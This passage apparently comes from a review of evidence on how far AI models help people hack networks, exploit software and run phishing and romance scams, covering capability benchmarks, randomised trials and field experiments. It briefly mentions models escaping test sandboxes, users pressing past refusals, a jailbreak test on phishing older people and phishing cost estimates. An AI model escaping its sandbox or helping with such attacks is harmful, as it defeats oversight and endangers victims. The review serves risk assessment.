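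The models' results differed more on the range. Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish. AISI first reported that it did so in two of ten attempts, and later gave the figure as three of ten. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office network rather than in the industrial controls.

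With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six could partly be luck. The step counts are more informative. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished three runs in ten would have to complete each step 96 per cent of the time, and would average about 18 steps per run. AISI observed an average of 22, which suggests that failures cluster at a few hard steps, so a new version that gets past one of them could improve suddenly.

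The two versions also explain part of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. Epoch AI points out that people who found it no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for the early version, while Anthropic's partners received the stronger one. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks ten times each, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative. On CyberGym, the model scored 83 per cent against 67 for Opus 4.6, but Epoch AI estimates that unclear task descriptions limit the highest achievable score to 95 per cent or lower.

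Epoch AI combined the available benchmarks into one index, which mostly covers writing exploits. On that index, the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The ranges overlap, but the central estimates support Anthropic's claim of a large improvement at exploitation.

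### The Firefox test and its missing defences

Anthropic compared models using Firefox 147, a version of Mozilla's web browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in it, which Mozilla fixed in the next release, but had turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a formal test. It gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and ran five trials from each group, 250 in all. A model earned half a point for a controlled crash and a full point for running code of its own choosing to read and copy a secret file.

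Carlini and colleagues counted 181 full and 29 partial successes for Mythos Preview, which together made up 84 per cent of its trials. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least partly in 15.2 per cent of trials, according to *Firefox 147*, an online guide to the results in the system card.

Critics object that the model attacked only part of the browser. It worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, without the process sandbox and other defences that Firefox normally has. The sandbox is meant to stop an attacker who takes over the engine from reaching the rest of the computer, so a thief who wanted to infect a bank employee through a web page would need a way past it as well. Anthropic's system card clearly describes the missing protections, but people came to summarise the result as "exploits Firefox".

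The other objection is that the successful runs lacked variety. Anthropic found that almost all of them relied on the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes they started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still had some success in 85.2 per cent of trials, but it achieved full code execution in only 4.4 per cent, down from about 72 per cent. Opus 4.6 had partial success in 7.6 per cent and essentially no full successes. Mythos Preview therefore kept a very large lead at gaining partial control, but its rate of complete exploits depended heavily on two unusually good bugs. This gives defenders limited reassurance, because an attacker needs only one good bug and the model very reliably chose the best ones.

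ExploitBench partly addresses the first objection because it leaves the browser engine's standard protections on. Anthropic ran the Claude models on it and gave the results to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Every model could trigger the flaws, but Anthropic saw no model older than Opus 4.6 get further than that. Mythos Preview got the furthest. Even the top score means control only of code inside the browser's sandbox, not of the computer.

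### Finding a flaw and recognising one

In all of these exploit tests, the model starts from a flaw that someone else has found. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE responded that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented.

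AISLE had isolated the relevant code before showing it to the models, which removed much of the work. A large program contains thousands of functions, almost all of them sound. Suppose one function in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and a small model spots it 90 per cent of the time when shown that function. If the model also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound functions, a search of the whole program produces about 500 false alarms, all of which somebody has to check. A model that wrongly flags only one sound function in 1,000 produces about ten, which an engineer could check in a few days. Both models might pass a test that showed them only the flawed function.

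Giving a model preselected code also signals that the code is worth examining, and removes the need to work out which distant parts of a program combine to create the flaw. AISLE's result therefore shows that Mythos Preview was not the only model able to recognise such flaws, but not that small models could have discovered them unaided. A defender could pair a cheap model with other tools that narrow the search. Anthropic's method also relied on volume, with about a thousand runs for the OpenBSD search at a total cost of under 20,000 dollars, according to Carlini and colleagues.

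Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test of the ability to find flaws, because its code is among the most heavily audited and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. The result suggests that earlier models had already caught most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl, although heavily audited code leaves little for any tool to find.

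Epoch AI concludes that models have clearly improved at exploiting software flaws, and less clearly at finding them. Recorded flaws rose steeply after April, but so did spending on the search, because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in model credits to partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted release. Nobody ran earlier models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI thinks the clearer gains are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both come partly from skill at exploitation, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. These gains could matter more than a higher rate of discovery to a criminal without a staff of analysts.

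### Scores in money

Some benchmarks measure results in money by having models attack smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold cryptocurrency and transfer it automatically. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model receives a contract's code, looks for a flaw and attacks a simulated copy, and the main score is the value it would have stolen. In Anthropic's first tests, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for about $550 million in simulated theft. Mythos Preview later exploited all 405 by Epoch AI's count, which allows eight attempts at each contract.

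The total is a poor guide to how much a criminal could earn today. Money scores depend on how much each contract held, so one contract with a large balance can count for more than a hundred with small ones. The thefts are also public, so models may have read about them in training. To limit this problem, Anthropic separately tested 34 contracts that thieves had attacked after March 2025, and there the best models together took at most 4.6 million dollars. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in 2026, also tests whether agents can do the defensive work of finding and repairing flaws in contracts.

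Smart contracts are unusually favourable targets for an attacker because their code is often public and a successful exploit can move the money in the same step. A bank's software is private, and an attacker who gains access to it still has to move the money.

### After April: new models and the open-weight gap

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from Irregular, it finished 36.7 per cent of runs, against 29.2 for Mythos Preview and 16.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic, it is better at finding vulnerabilities and breaks out of its test environment less often (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

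These are the developer's own results, and outside testing has lagged behind the releases. In late November, AISI's list of publications included no capability test of Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same model as Fable, which anyone can use but which has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

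AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched closed models four months older on the narrow tasks and one nearly seven months older on the range. AISI warned that this gap could not be used to predict how soon open models will match the jump in capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

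The British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after a model first did so. By then, four publicly available closed models had also finished it.

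| Model on The Last Ones | Reported in 2026 | Full completions | Average steps of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
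| Most capable US models | July | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The gap was much wider in exploit development. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, but the best US models did so on 20 on average. A single figure for the gap in months therefore does not show how much it varies by task. Open models are close behind at getting through a weakly defended network with known kinds of weakness, and much further behind at writing difficult exploits for well-protected software.

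The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, so the comparison measures ability rather than what customers could get from the models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full range run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

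### Defenders, real networks and money

The Last Ones test begins after someone has broken into the network. Nobody is monitoring the network, which has no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In a separate test that Anthropic describes, an early version of the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox.

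Even modest detection would greatly reduce success rates. If a model would otherwise finish the range 60 per cent of the time, defenders with a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it at each of the 32 steps would cut that to about 12 per cent. A 1 per cent chance at each step would cut it to about 43 per cent. Agents that work by trial and error may also be easy to notice, because every failed attempt can leave a trace. AISI has not yet published results from the monitored ranges it is building, so outsiders cannot tell whether models would learn to avoid detection when there are signs that they are being monitored.

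The designers of a range also make sure there is a route for the solver to find, while a bank's network may have no usable route from a given starting point, or several that its staff have never noticed. The bank's network may have thousands of machines, old software with no documentation and business systems that exist nowhere else. These differences don't all favour the defender. A large, neglected network could be easier to break into than the range, and people who attack many firms can choose the easiest.

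The tests also leave out the human user, so a model's score can't show how well a novice would choose targets, supply access or respond when the agent went wrong. Irregular judges in *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model's gains matter most to novices and moderately skilled operators, which may be right, but no novices took part in the tests.

To steal from a bank, an intruder who controls its network would still have to learn who approves payments, get a false payment through checks that may require two people, send it to accounts the intruder controls, and move the money on before the bank can recall it. The Last Ones ends before any of these steps. For extortion or sabotage, though, control of the network may be enough.

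## Trials with human participants, with and without AI

Uplift depends on people, and a model's score leaves them out. A user may ask a capable model for the wrong thing, misunderstand a correct answer or give up. Randomised trials take these failures into account. Researchers assign volunteers by chance to work with or without AI, which spreads skill, patience and experience about evenly across the two groups. If the groups' results then differ by more than luck would explain, the AI probably caused the difference. The usual estimate is

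uplift = (share of the AI group that succeeds) − (share of the comparison group that succeeds),

in percentage points. Dividing the first share by the second gives the ratio U that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a hacking trial of this kind, focused on attackers below expert level. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, including both novices and people with technical experience, attempted challenges that made up three attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI, which they used as a chatbot, with models that included OpenAI's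 o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, despite having eight hours.

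The trial's firmest result is that almost none of the volunteers given 2025 chatbots completed a difficult attack in a day. The chatbots therefore cannot have raised the success rate much, since an uplift of 40 percentage points, for example, would require at least 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them throughout. Help with the early stages does not complete an attack, but it could lead more people to try one. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

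Two biology trials show a similar contrast between short tasks and long ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used short questions and coding tasks, and found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of practical laboratory work, and found no clear uplift from models over the internet alone.

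RAND also compared speed. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was significant. These figures are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI enables a slow novice to finish, that person's long time makes the AI group look slower, while a similar novice without AI fails and is left out of the comparison.

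Safeguards hindered some participants. Half of the AI group had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those people (about one in five of the whole group) needed three or more follow-ups. The results are therefore weaker evidence about attackers who use a model without safeguards.

### What "not significant" means in a small trial

People often read "no significant uplift" as "no uplift". An example with invented group sizes shows why that is wrong. Suppose 40 novices work with AI and 40 without, and 68 and 50 per cent of them succeed. The standard error of the 18-point difference is

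√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 40 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.108,

or about 11 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about minus 3 to plus 39 points. It includes zero, so the result is not significant. But it also includes 30 points, which would be a very large gain. The trial has failed to distinguish between a useless tool and a powerful one.

If the true gain were 18 percentage points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 38 per cent of the time. Researchers normally aim for 80 per cent, which would take about 115 people in each group. To detect a gain of 5 points from the same starting level at that rate, they would need more than 1,500 in each.

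Comparing novices with technical participants is even harder, because both estimates contain error. If 75 per cent of 40 technical participants succeeded with AI and 70 per cent of another 40 succeeded without it, the novices' gain would be 13 points larger, with an interval from about minus 16 to plus 42. RAND's figures of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants are therefore only weak evidence that AI helps novices more, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for this as limited.

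A trial needs fewer participants if each one works both with and without AI, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this crossover design to study whether models help freelance developers repair vulnerabilities. By its calculation, detecting a medium-sized effect requires 60 participants. The design suits attack chains less well, because people who learn a technique with AI's help will still know it when they later work without it.

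### The same challenges with an agent

A month after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up that made the earlier results look outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

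RAND used newer models than the trial did, and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. A chatbot user has to describe the problem, run the suggested commands and report what happened, and can make a mistake at each step. An agent takes over all of these steps. Because RAND made both changes at once, its results can't show how much each contributed.

The follow-up was also not a second randomised trial. RAND recruited no new participants and had no comparison group, and researchers rather than novices gave the instructions. Nor were all the runs independent, because one model used progress that another model had already made on the target. This saved time and money, so that run probably understates what an attack on a fresh system would require.

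Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these challenges. This inference about novices is fairly safe, since the agent needed so little from its user. They concede that some people without technical skills would find installation daunting, but expect that barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with it.

### What people do with AI under pressure

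A study of a university hacking competition separates the effects of newer models and of agents somewhat better. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. They gave participants a chat assistant with a choice of Claude models and, alongside the contest, ran autonomous agents built on the same models on the same challenges.

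The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. With an older, weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the same agent scored only 1,100. Letting the model act on its own evidently helped a great deal, but only when the model was good enough. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because this was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, and each had up to three attempts at every challenge.

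The human teams came to use the assistant like an agent. Before the contest, 80 per cent of the participants expected to work with AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They typically ran suggested commands and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and concluded that users were essentially passing messages between the AI and the computer.

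In Tang and colleagues' study, low-scoring teams often handed the assistant the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for novices' requests overall. One participant with no experience did much better, solving several challenges by asking the assistant for explanations and using them in the next request. The study had no group without AI, so it is better evidence of how people used AI than of how much they gained from it.

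A student competition described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) produced a similar pattern. On average, the seventeen teams that directed a model step by step solved 2.7 challenges, the two that used agents solved 5.5, and the three that combined the approaches solved 7.7. The agent groups are very small, and the students who built agents may have been more skilled to begin with.

### Large competitions and self-selection

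Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a three-day competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3 per cent of the 120 teams using AI agents under human direction solved at least one, compared with 46 per cent of the 958 human-only teams.

The numbers are large enough to rule out luck, but the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. Connecting an agent to a competition platform takes some skill, so the AI-assisted teams may have been stronger from the start. Hack The Box's next report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, makes this more plausible. In the company's 2026 competition for businesses, agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but in only 33 of the top 100. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *The best human hacking team still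 out-solved the best AI team* that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. Hack The Box itself warns that the association between agent use and rank does not prove that agents improved performance.

NeuroGrid's headline figure, a solve rate 3.2 times higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. The company worked out the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose 60 per cent of AI-assisted teams and 50 per cent of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 5 and 1 per cent solve another. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about 1.3 times as many challenges per team. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box found solve rates of 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of about 1.7.

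The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box takes this as a sign that elite humans still lead, but there were eight times as many human-only teams, so one of them would have had an 89 per cent chance of winning even if every team had been equally good.

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares several years of results from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's competition for students and other learners. The share of active first-time entrants who solved at least one hard challenge was 20 to 26 per cent in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and nearly half in 2026. Among American middle and high school teams, the share rose from about one in five to half in a single year. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so the organisers had to rank them by speed.

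Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible cause, but they have no record of who used it for which challenge. Easier challenges can also cause such a rise, as they did in 2022, when the organisers expanded the beginner track. Still, the organisers saw some participants use agents in 2026, and the rise that year fits the difference RAND found between chatbots and agents.

### Do novices gain more than experts?

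Governments worry most about novices because there are so many of them. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than experienced people on the easiest chain, but this may be because experienced people had less room to improve. If 85 per cent of a group can already complete a task, AI can raise that rate by at most 15 percentage points.

In NeuroGrid, the advantage of AI-assisted teams fell from 3.2 times across all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. This drop may not reflect the same levelling effect, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their contest results, not their earlier experience. Teams at the top of a ranking have all solved many challenges, so their solve rates have to be fairly close.

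Hack The Box reports that the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than the best human-only ones. Its report also gives AI-assisted teams a 43 per cent speed advantage across all teams that solved something, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes AI-assisted teams as marginally slower on average. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

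Tang and colleagues found that skill with AI could partly replace knowledge of security. Of the participants with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64 per cent achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85 per cent of those with neither solved at most one challenge. However, participants rated their AI expertise by how many security challenges they had previously solved with AI. Those in the "high" group had solved more than five, so they were not complete beginners. Some of the evidence on real beginners is very thin. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) covers a single student, one of its two authors, who used an agent for almost a year.

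Chatbots seem to have helped novices most with easy tasks and early steps, while people with more skill got further on hard tasks because they could describe the problem and recognise a bad answer. RAND's follow-up suggests that the difference between the two groups shrinks when an agent can finish the task without that guidance.

### Volunteers, criminals and old results

Some differences between volunteers and criminals make these trials understate what criminals could do with AI, and others make them overstate it. A criminal can spend months on a target, pay for help, look for models without safeguards and move on to an easier victim. RAND's participants had eight hours and a fixed set of challenges. But the researchers gave them targets known to be vulnerable. Nobody was trying to catch them, and they lost nothing if they failed, whereas a criminal may go to prison.

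Real cases can show whether people with little skill succeed outside the laboratory. Fadilpašić (2026) reports one such success in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. However, real cases have no comparison group and leave out the people who tried and failed.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. RAND published its results almost nine months after the trial began. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have grown nearly fourfold in that time. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

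Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the conversations from the biology trial with 153 novices to help explain why the novices failed. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models of mid-2025 had frequently given incorrect advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. A better model can fix that problem, so the trial's result is a poor guide to what novices could do now. Many observers had blamed the novices' lack of practical experience, which a better model might not fix.

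### When the agent does most of the work

"Human uplift" describes a change in what people can achieve, which is what matters to a victim, although the term suggests that the people themselves improve. Suppose novices without AI complete an attack chain 2 per cent of the time and an agent completes it every time. U, the ratio of the two success rates, is then 50 for anyone who can start the agent, even though the user contributes almost nothing and may learn nothing. A trial that gives everyone a working agent and a chosen target would therefore mostly repeat a test of the agent alone.

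People still differ in other abilities. For example, a novice may be unable to obtain and set up an agent, choose a worthwhile target or recover when the agent gets stuck. Trials could measure these abilities by starting earlier, giving participants an aim instead of a system to attack. They could also include defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which people detect and counter the attack, but acknowledge that these would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Human expertise may matter more in such tests, because an agent that succeeds against a passive target could need guidance when someone starts to block it.

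Measuring uplift among experts poses a different problem. A specialist who can already break into a system might use AI agents to attack 50 systems in the time that one used to take. A trial that gives each person a single target and records only whether the attack succeeds would show no uplift, even though the number of victims could rise fiftyfold.

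## Experiments on phishing and scams

Most fraud needs no rare technical skill. A fraudster has to write fluently, find out about the victim and keep a conversation going, all of which ordinary people can do. An AI system that writes no better than a competent person may still help a great deal if it does the work for a few cents. Cost per victim is therefore often a better measure of uplift in fraud than whether someone can complete the task, which is what most of the hacking trials tested.

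Fraud also depends on how another person reacts, so experimenters have to deceive real people or ask them to imagine being deceived. Because experimenters cannot ethically take anyone's savings, nearly all experiments end when the participant clicks, answers a survey question or does a harmless favour.

### The 2024 spear-phishing experiment

Mass phishing sends everyone the same message, while spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. Tailoring used to take a person's time, and *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) argued that language models would narrow the cost difference between the two. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 101 people recruited in and around universities, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The participants were randomly assigned to four groups. They expected marketing emails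 and did not know the study was about phishing.

| Who wrote the email | How far it was tailored | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | Barely | 12% |
| Human expert | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | Individually, from a web search | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | Individually, with corrections | 56% |

The AI tool's profiles of its targets were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. The expert's and the AI's emails had equal click rates, both clearly higher than the control email's. But with about 25 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the two are equally skilled, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference in click rates extends about 28 percentage points either way.

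Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed that an email took an expert 30 minutes and an AI user one minute plus five cents, and that building the AI tool took 260 hours and cost 16,120 dollars. They concluded that AI phishing becomes more profitable than expert phishing at around 5,000 targets, whatever share of clicks leads to money. That share makes no difference because both methods get almost the same number of clicks, so only the saving in labour matters. At the Russian wage they used for a low-paid attacker, 5.47 dollars an hour, AI saves about 2.60 dollars per email, and

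16,120 ÷ 2.60 ≈ 6,200 targets,

slightly more than their round figure. At the American wage they used, the threshold would be about 970. If a coding agent cut the building time from 260 hours to ten, a low-paid attacker would need only about 240 targets.

Beating an expert does not guarantee a profit, however. In the same model, AI phishing breaks even at 10,213 targets if 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, and at 54,123 if only 0.6 per cent do. Heiding and colleagues took these percentages from online marketing because they had no credible figure for fraud. They also left out the time needed to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge makes phishing look more profitable than it is. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), cites an earlier simulation in which phishing paid so badly that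 only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up.

The model also counts 30 minutes of the expert's time for every recipient, although in the experiment one email served the whole group. If those 30 minutes cover 25 recipients, an expert paid American wages makes about 52 dollars an hour instead of losing 31, compared with 66 for the AI user (both at the 2.35 per cent rate). AI's cost advantage is therefore much smaller when many recipients can share an email than when they differ too much for that.

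### Larger tests since then

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test on the 7,741 employees of a German university. The system used freely available models on local hardware to search for each employee's email address, write a profile and compose a message. About 10 per cent of the people sent these tailored emails clicked, compared with about 4 per cent of those sent generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. A security researcher also tailored emails by hand to 100 employees, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2 per cent clicked.

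The researcher's emails were much more persuasive than the models' but took far longer to write. At those rates, a person would get about two clicks per hour of work, while the models got about eight per hour on a single graphics processor, at three cents an email. Writing the email personally would therefore still work better for a criminal targeting one particular executive, but the models would work better if anyone at the institution would do.

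In a phishing experiment by Czybik and colleagues, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among similar people. The paper says tailoring almost tripled the rate, but this overstates the effect because the system could tailor emails only to employees with a public profile, while most of the generic emails went to employees without one. The lower figure comes from a comparison with 600 people who had a public profile but received generic emails, about 6 per cent of whom clicked. Employees with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others, apparently in part because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails.

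Results differ on whether AI matches a human expert, and the choice of model may explain much of the difference. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small open models and found in an informal trial that ChatGPT wrote better profiles. Neither group tested the frontier models of late 2026. AI matched humans earlier on emails that need little tailoring. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that AI-written emails imitating internal messages worked as well as human-written ones at a large educational organisation.

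Older people are frequent targets of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers, and 12 people clicked. The test, run with the news agency Reuters, used nine different emails from five chatbots (Carrier Management, 2025). The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people but does not measure uplift.

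In *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues examined which personal details make a message convincing. They asked 180 American workers to judge emails and told them the emails were simulated phishing. GPT-4o wrote the emails using four increasing amounts of information about each person's job. The share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9 per cent when the model was given only the workplace to 43.0 per cent when it was also given the person's name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. The share in which they said they would report the email fell from about 25 to 16 per cent, which matters to an employer because one report can protect everyone else.

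Details made an email more convincing only when they matched the participant's work. Participants became suspicious when an email mentioned duties they did not have, or made a request that would normally reach them by phone or on an internal system. Participants knew that every email was fake and only said what they would do, so the percentages cannot predict real clicks. The comparison between levels is more reliable, because every participant judged emails at all four.

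### A week of conversation

Romance-baiting scams take much more labour than phishing because the scammer befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks before steering them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to work in scam compounds. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent found victims and built trust, mostly by following scripts.

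Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the trust-building. They told volunteers to expect WhatsApp chats with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that imitated human typing habits and delays. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the human.

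Those percentages correspond to ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, an exact test gives p = 0.03, but if two of them obeyed only the human, p rises to 0.11. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool for the AI and a puzzle game for the human, which may explain part of the difference. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their jobs, and they lacked the experience of a practised scammer. The trial is therefore better evidence that an AI can maintain a trusted false identity for a week than that it outperforms professional criminals.

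Installing a free app is also very different from sending money. It takes a minute and is easy to undo, and people who have joined a university study have reason to expect that nobody will harm them. Someone about to transfer their savings has much more to lose, and more time and reason to consult a relative or the bank. Real scammers try to overcome victims' reluctance by showing them false profits and allowing small withdrawals. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists take over for this stage because a mistake could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues say that their compliance rates do not predict financial losses.

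The compounds also have less financial reason to automate because, according to the insiders, trafficked workers still cost less than AI models that could replace them. The compounds mostly used AI to make those workers more productive. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that ChatGPT was part of daily operations, routinely used to translate, polish and draft messages. Translation may be the largest gain in ability, because it lets a worker court victims whose language they don't speak. If AI did take over the trust-building, the number of specialists who can extract the money might then limit how many scams the compounds could complete.

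### Imitated voices and faces

Banks have particular reason to worry about imitated voices, because staff may approve a transfer based on a phone call from someone they think they recognise. The experiments mostly test whether people can identify AI speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half with AI voices and half with human ones. The listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The test used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general. Customers who can't tell the difference may also distrust genuine calls from their bank.

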